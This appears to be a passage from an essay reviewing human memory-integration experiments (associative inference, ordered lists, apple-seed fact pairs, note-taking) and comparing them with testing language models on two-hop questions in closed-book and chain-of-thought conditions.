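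Several of Banino and colleagues' results favour the view that people combine facts when asked a question, rather than while learning them. People took 4.7 seconds to connect A with C, compared with 2.8 seconds for A with B and 3.6 for B with C, as if they needed an extra step. People who remembered better which objects had appeared together were also better at inference, whereas merging the pairs in memory should make it harder to remember which objects had appeared together. A computer model that kept the pairs separate and joined them at the test fitted the results better than three models that merged them during learning. However, the team did not test every kind of merging, and a weak merged memory could also be slow to use.

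The results on ordered lists suggest that people combine facts while learning them. In both Kumaran's and Berens and Bird's experiments, accuracy rose with the distance between items in the list. It should have fallen if people had to recall neighbouring pairs and string them together to answer. If they recalled each pair with a probability of 90%, for example, they would succeed 81% of the time when comparing B with D, which takes two pairs, and 66% of the time when comparing B with F, which takes four. The rise makes sense if people have already placed the items along a line, where distant items are easier to tell apart.

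Recordings of brain activity provide more evidence for combining during learning. Liu, Johansson and Bramão (2026), in *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations*, showed 36 people short animated films in which one character met a second, and later films in which the second met a third. When brain activity during a later film resembled activity during the earlier one, people were more likely to connect the first character with the third. When the activity differed, they better remembered which characters had met. The brain may therefore store both a joined memory and separate memories of the same events.

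Varga and Manns (2021), in *Delta-modulated cortical alpha oscillations support new knowledge generation through memory integration*, recorded the brain activity of 80 students as they read general-knowledge facts. For example, the students read that apple seeds are called pips and, a few sentences later, that cyanide is found in pips. They were tested on conclusions that combined two facts, such as that apple seeds contain cyanide. In the higher-scoring half of the students, activity across the brain was more synchronised when they read the second fact of a pair than when they read the first. The lower-scoring half showed no such increase. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that successful students began to connect the facts as they read.

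People probably join facts during learning in some circumstances and when asked a question in others. Berens and Bird (2017), in *The role of the hippocampus in generalizing configural relationships*, found that activity in one part of the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, predicted success at generalising, whether measured late in learning or during the test. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, conclude that people probably use several strategies. They warn that these strategies are hard to distinguish in brain scans, because one memory that reactivates another looks much like a joined memory. In their 2022 paper, Berens and Bird suggest that people join facts during learning if they rehearse them often, and when asked a question if they encountered them only once.

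The comparison with models depends on when the student makes the inference. A student who works out that apple seeds contain cyanide while reading the second fact has that fact on the screen and needs only the first from memory. Similarly, the prompt in Talmor and colleagues' question about whales stated one of the two facts. An inference made while reading is therefore weaker support for withholding both facts from a model's prompt than one made when answering the question.

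### Facts that people hold but don't connect

The test with apple seeds is the closest human counterpart to a closed-book question about newly learned facts, and people do rather badly on it. Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, gave it to 104 adults, mainly to find out whether mild electrical stimulation of the brain would help. People read 60 facts one word at a time and, 5 to 10 minutes later, completed 30 sentences that each required two of them. They had unlimited time, but nobody had told them that the facts went together. The four groups averaged between 12.4 and 15.6 right answers out of 30, and the stimulation did not raise the average score.

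In the first experiment, people who had noticed that some facts were related averaged 16.3, and the others averaged 11.5. Noticing may have helped them combine the facts, or they may have noticed because they had already combined some. The experiment didn't test each fact alone, so the low scores could also reflect forgetting. Some right answers may have come from older knowledge, because people said they already knew 21–27% of the single facts. Varga and Manns dropped one of the 30 fact pairs because earlier research had shown that people could complete its sentence just as well without reading both facts.

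### Premises in view and notes on paper

People also reason with facts they can see, and often prefer to. *Information stored in memory affects abductive reasoning* (Klichowicz, Lippoldt and colleagues, 2021) compared this with reasoning from memory. Its 34 participants had to explain a series of observations, with the earlier observations and explanations either left on the screen or recalled from memory. People found the task harder when they had to recall more, and their eye movements changed. But the groups did not differ on every measure, so the experiment is better evidence that recall adds effort than that it makes reasoning worse.

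*Syllogistic reasoning tasks and working memory* reports a similar effect for syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two statements such as "all A are B". The load on working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, was heavier when the statements were shown one after the other than in an earlier study where both were visible. The comparison is indirect because the two conditions were tested in separate studies.

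Notes seem to help too. In *Deductive Reasoning and Working Memory Skills in Individuals with Blindness*, people blind from birth did better than sighted people on two working memory tests, but worse on a test of deductive arguments in which the sighted people could use pen and paper. Blindfolded sighted people also did worse than those who could see and take notes. The blindfold itself may have distracted them, so notes may not explain the whole difference. The same uncertainty affects the human scores on CLUTRR.

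Facts that a person has just seen are an intermediate case. Wright showed some 7-year-olds two pairs of coloured rods, put them out of sight, checked that the children remembered which was longer in each pair, and asked about the two rods they hadn't compared. Other children trained repeatedly on four pairs from a list of five. The children who had seen only two pairs, once each, did better at inference. Wright argues that the short task measures deliberate reasoning and the long one measures associations that build up through repetition. If so, a good score after long training is weak evidence that a person can reason from two facts step by step.

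### Which human task resembles which test

The four conditions for testing a model each have a rough human counterpart.

| What a person does | Closest condition for a model |
|---|---|
| Works through a report with a pen in hand | Facts in the prompt, reasoning written out |
| Glances at a report and answers at once | Facts in the prompt, answer-only |
| Recalls the facts and thinks them through | Facts in the weights, reasoning written out |
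| Gives an answer that learning has already worked out | Facts in the weights, answer-only |

Most of the experiments above belong in the third or fourth row. Their participants drew conclusions with no facts in view, so Kassner and colleagues were right that people can make inferences without seeing the facts. Withholding the facts from a model's prompt therefore has a clear human parallel.

The way people reason is a much weaker justification for forbidding intermediate steps. In the associative inference experiment, people had up to ten seconds to answer, so they could think of "blanket" on the way from the coffee to the cherries. Zhang and colleagues set no time limit. Silent thought, like a written chain of thought, lets a person recall one fact and use it as the cue for the next. A tester may have other reasons to forbid written steps, such as finding out how much a model can work out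 without them.

The fourth row applies to people who have learned an ordered list well and can tell immediately that B comes before F. Like Geerts and colleagues' small transformer, they may have combined the facts during training, so a quick right answer is weak evidence that they looked up two facts in a row.

### Whether a model's training is anything like learning

People and models may acquire facts too differently for any of these comparisons to hold. Kassner and colleagues note that BERT reads more text in training than a person could in a lifetime. Yet Banino and colleagues' participants remembered most pairs after seeing them once, while the one-layer BERT in the 2020 memory experiment recalled almost no facts it had seen fewer than 15 times. Kassner and colleagues also expected people to generalise differently from BERT, which treated almost every relation as symmetric. They thought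 people would assume that a new relation doesn't hold in both directions, because most English verbs describe relations that don't.

The kind of memory may matter more than the amount of reading. Singh and Schapiro describe a long-standing theory in which the hippocampus quickly stores individual events and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many events have in common. Training a model on large amounts of text is more like the slow process. A model's nearest equivalent to a memory of one recent event may be a sentence much earlier in its prompt. If so, a person who saw the coffee and the blanket ten minutes ago is more like a model with both pairs somewhere in a long prompt, and we could learn little from the laboratory results about facts in the weights.

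Berens and Bird's 2022 experiment partly addresses this objection. Participants learned one list the day before the test and another just before it, and their accuracy on the two lists did not differ detectably. People can therefore draw inferences from memories that are at least a day old. But a day is much shorter than the years in the Togo and Ghana example.

People and models learn differently, so comparing their scores is unsafe. If a person and a model both answer half of a set of two-hop questions correctly, they may have failed on the other half for unrelated reasons. But the case for withholding the facts doesn't depend on models learning as people do, because people ask chatbots questions every day without pasting in the facts needed to answer them.
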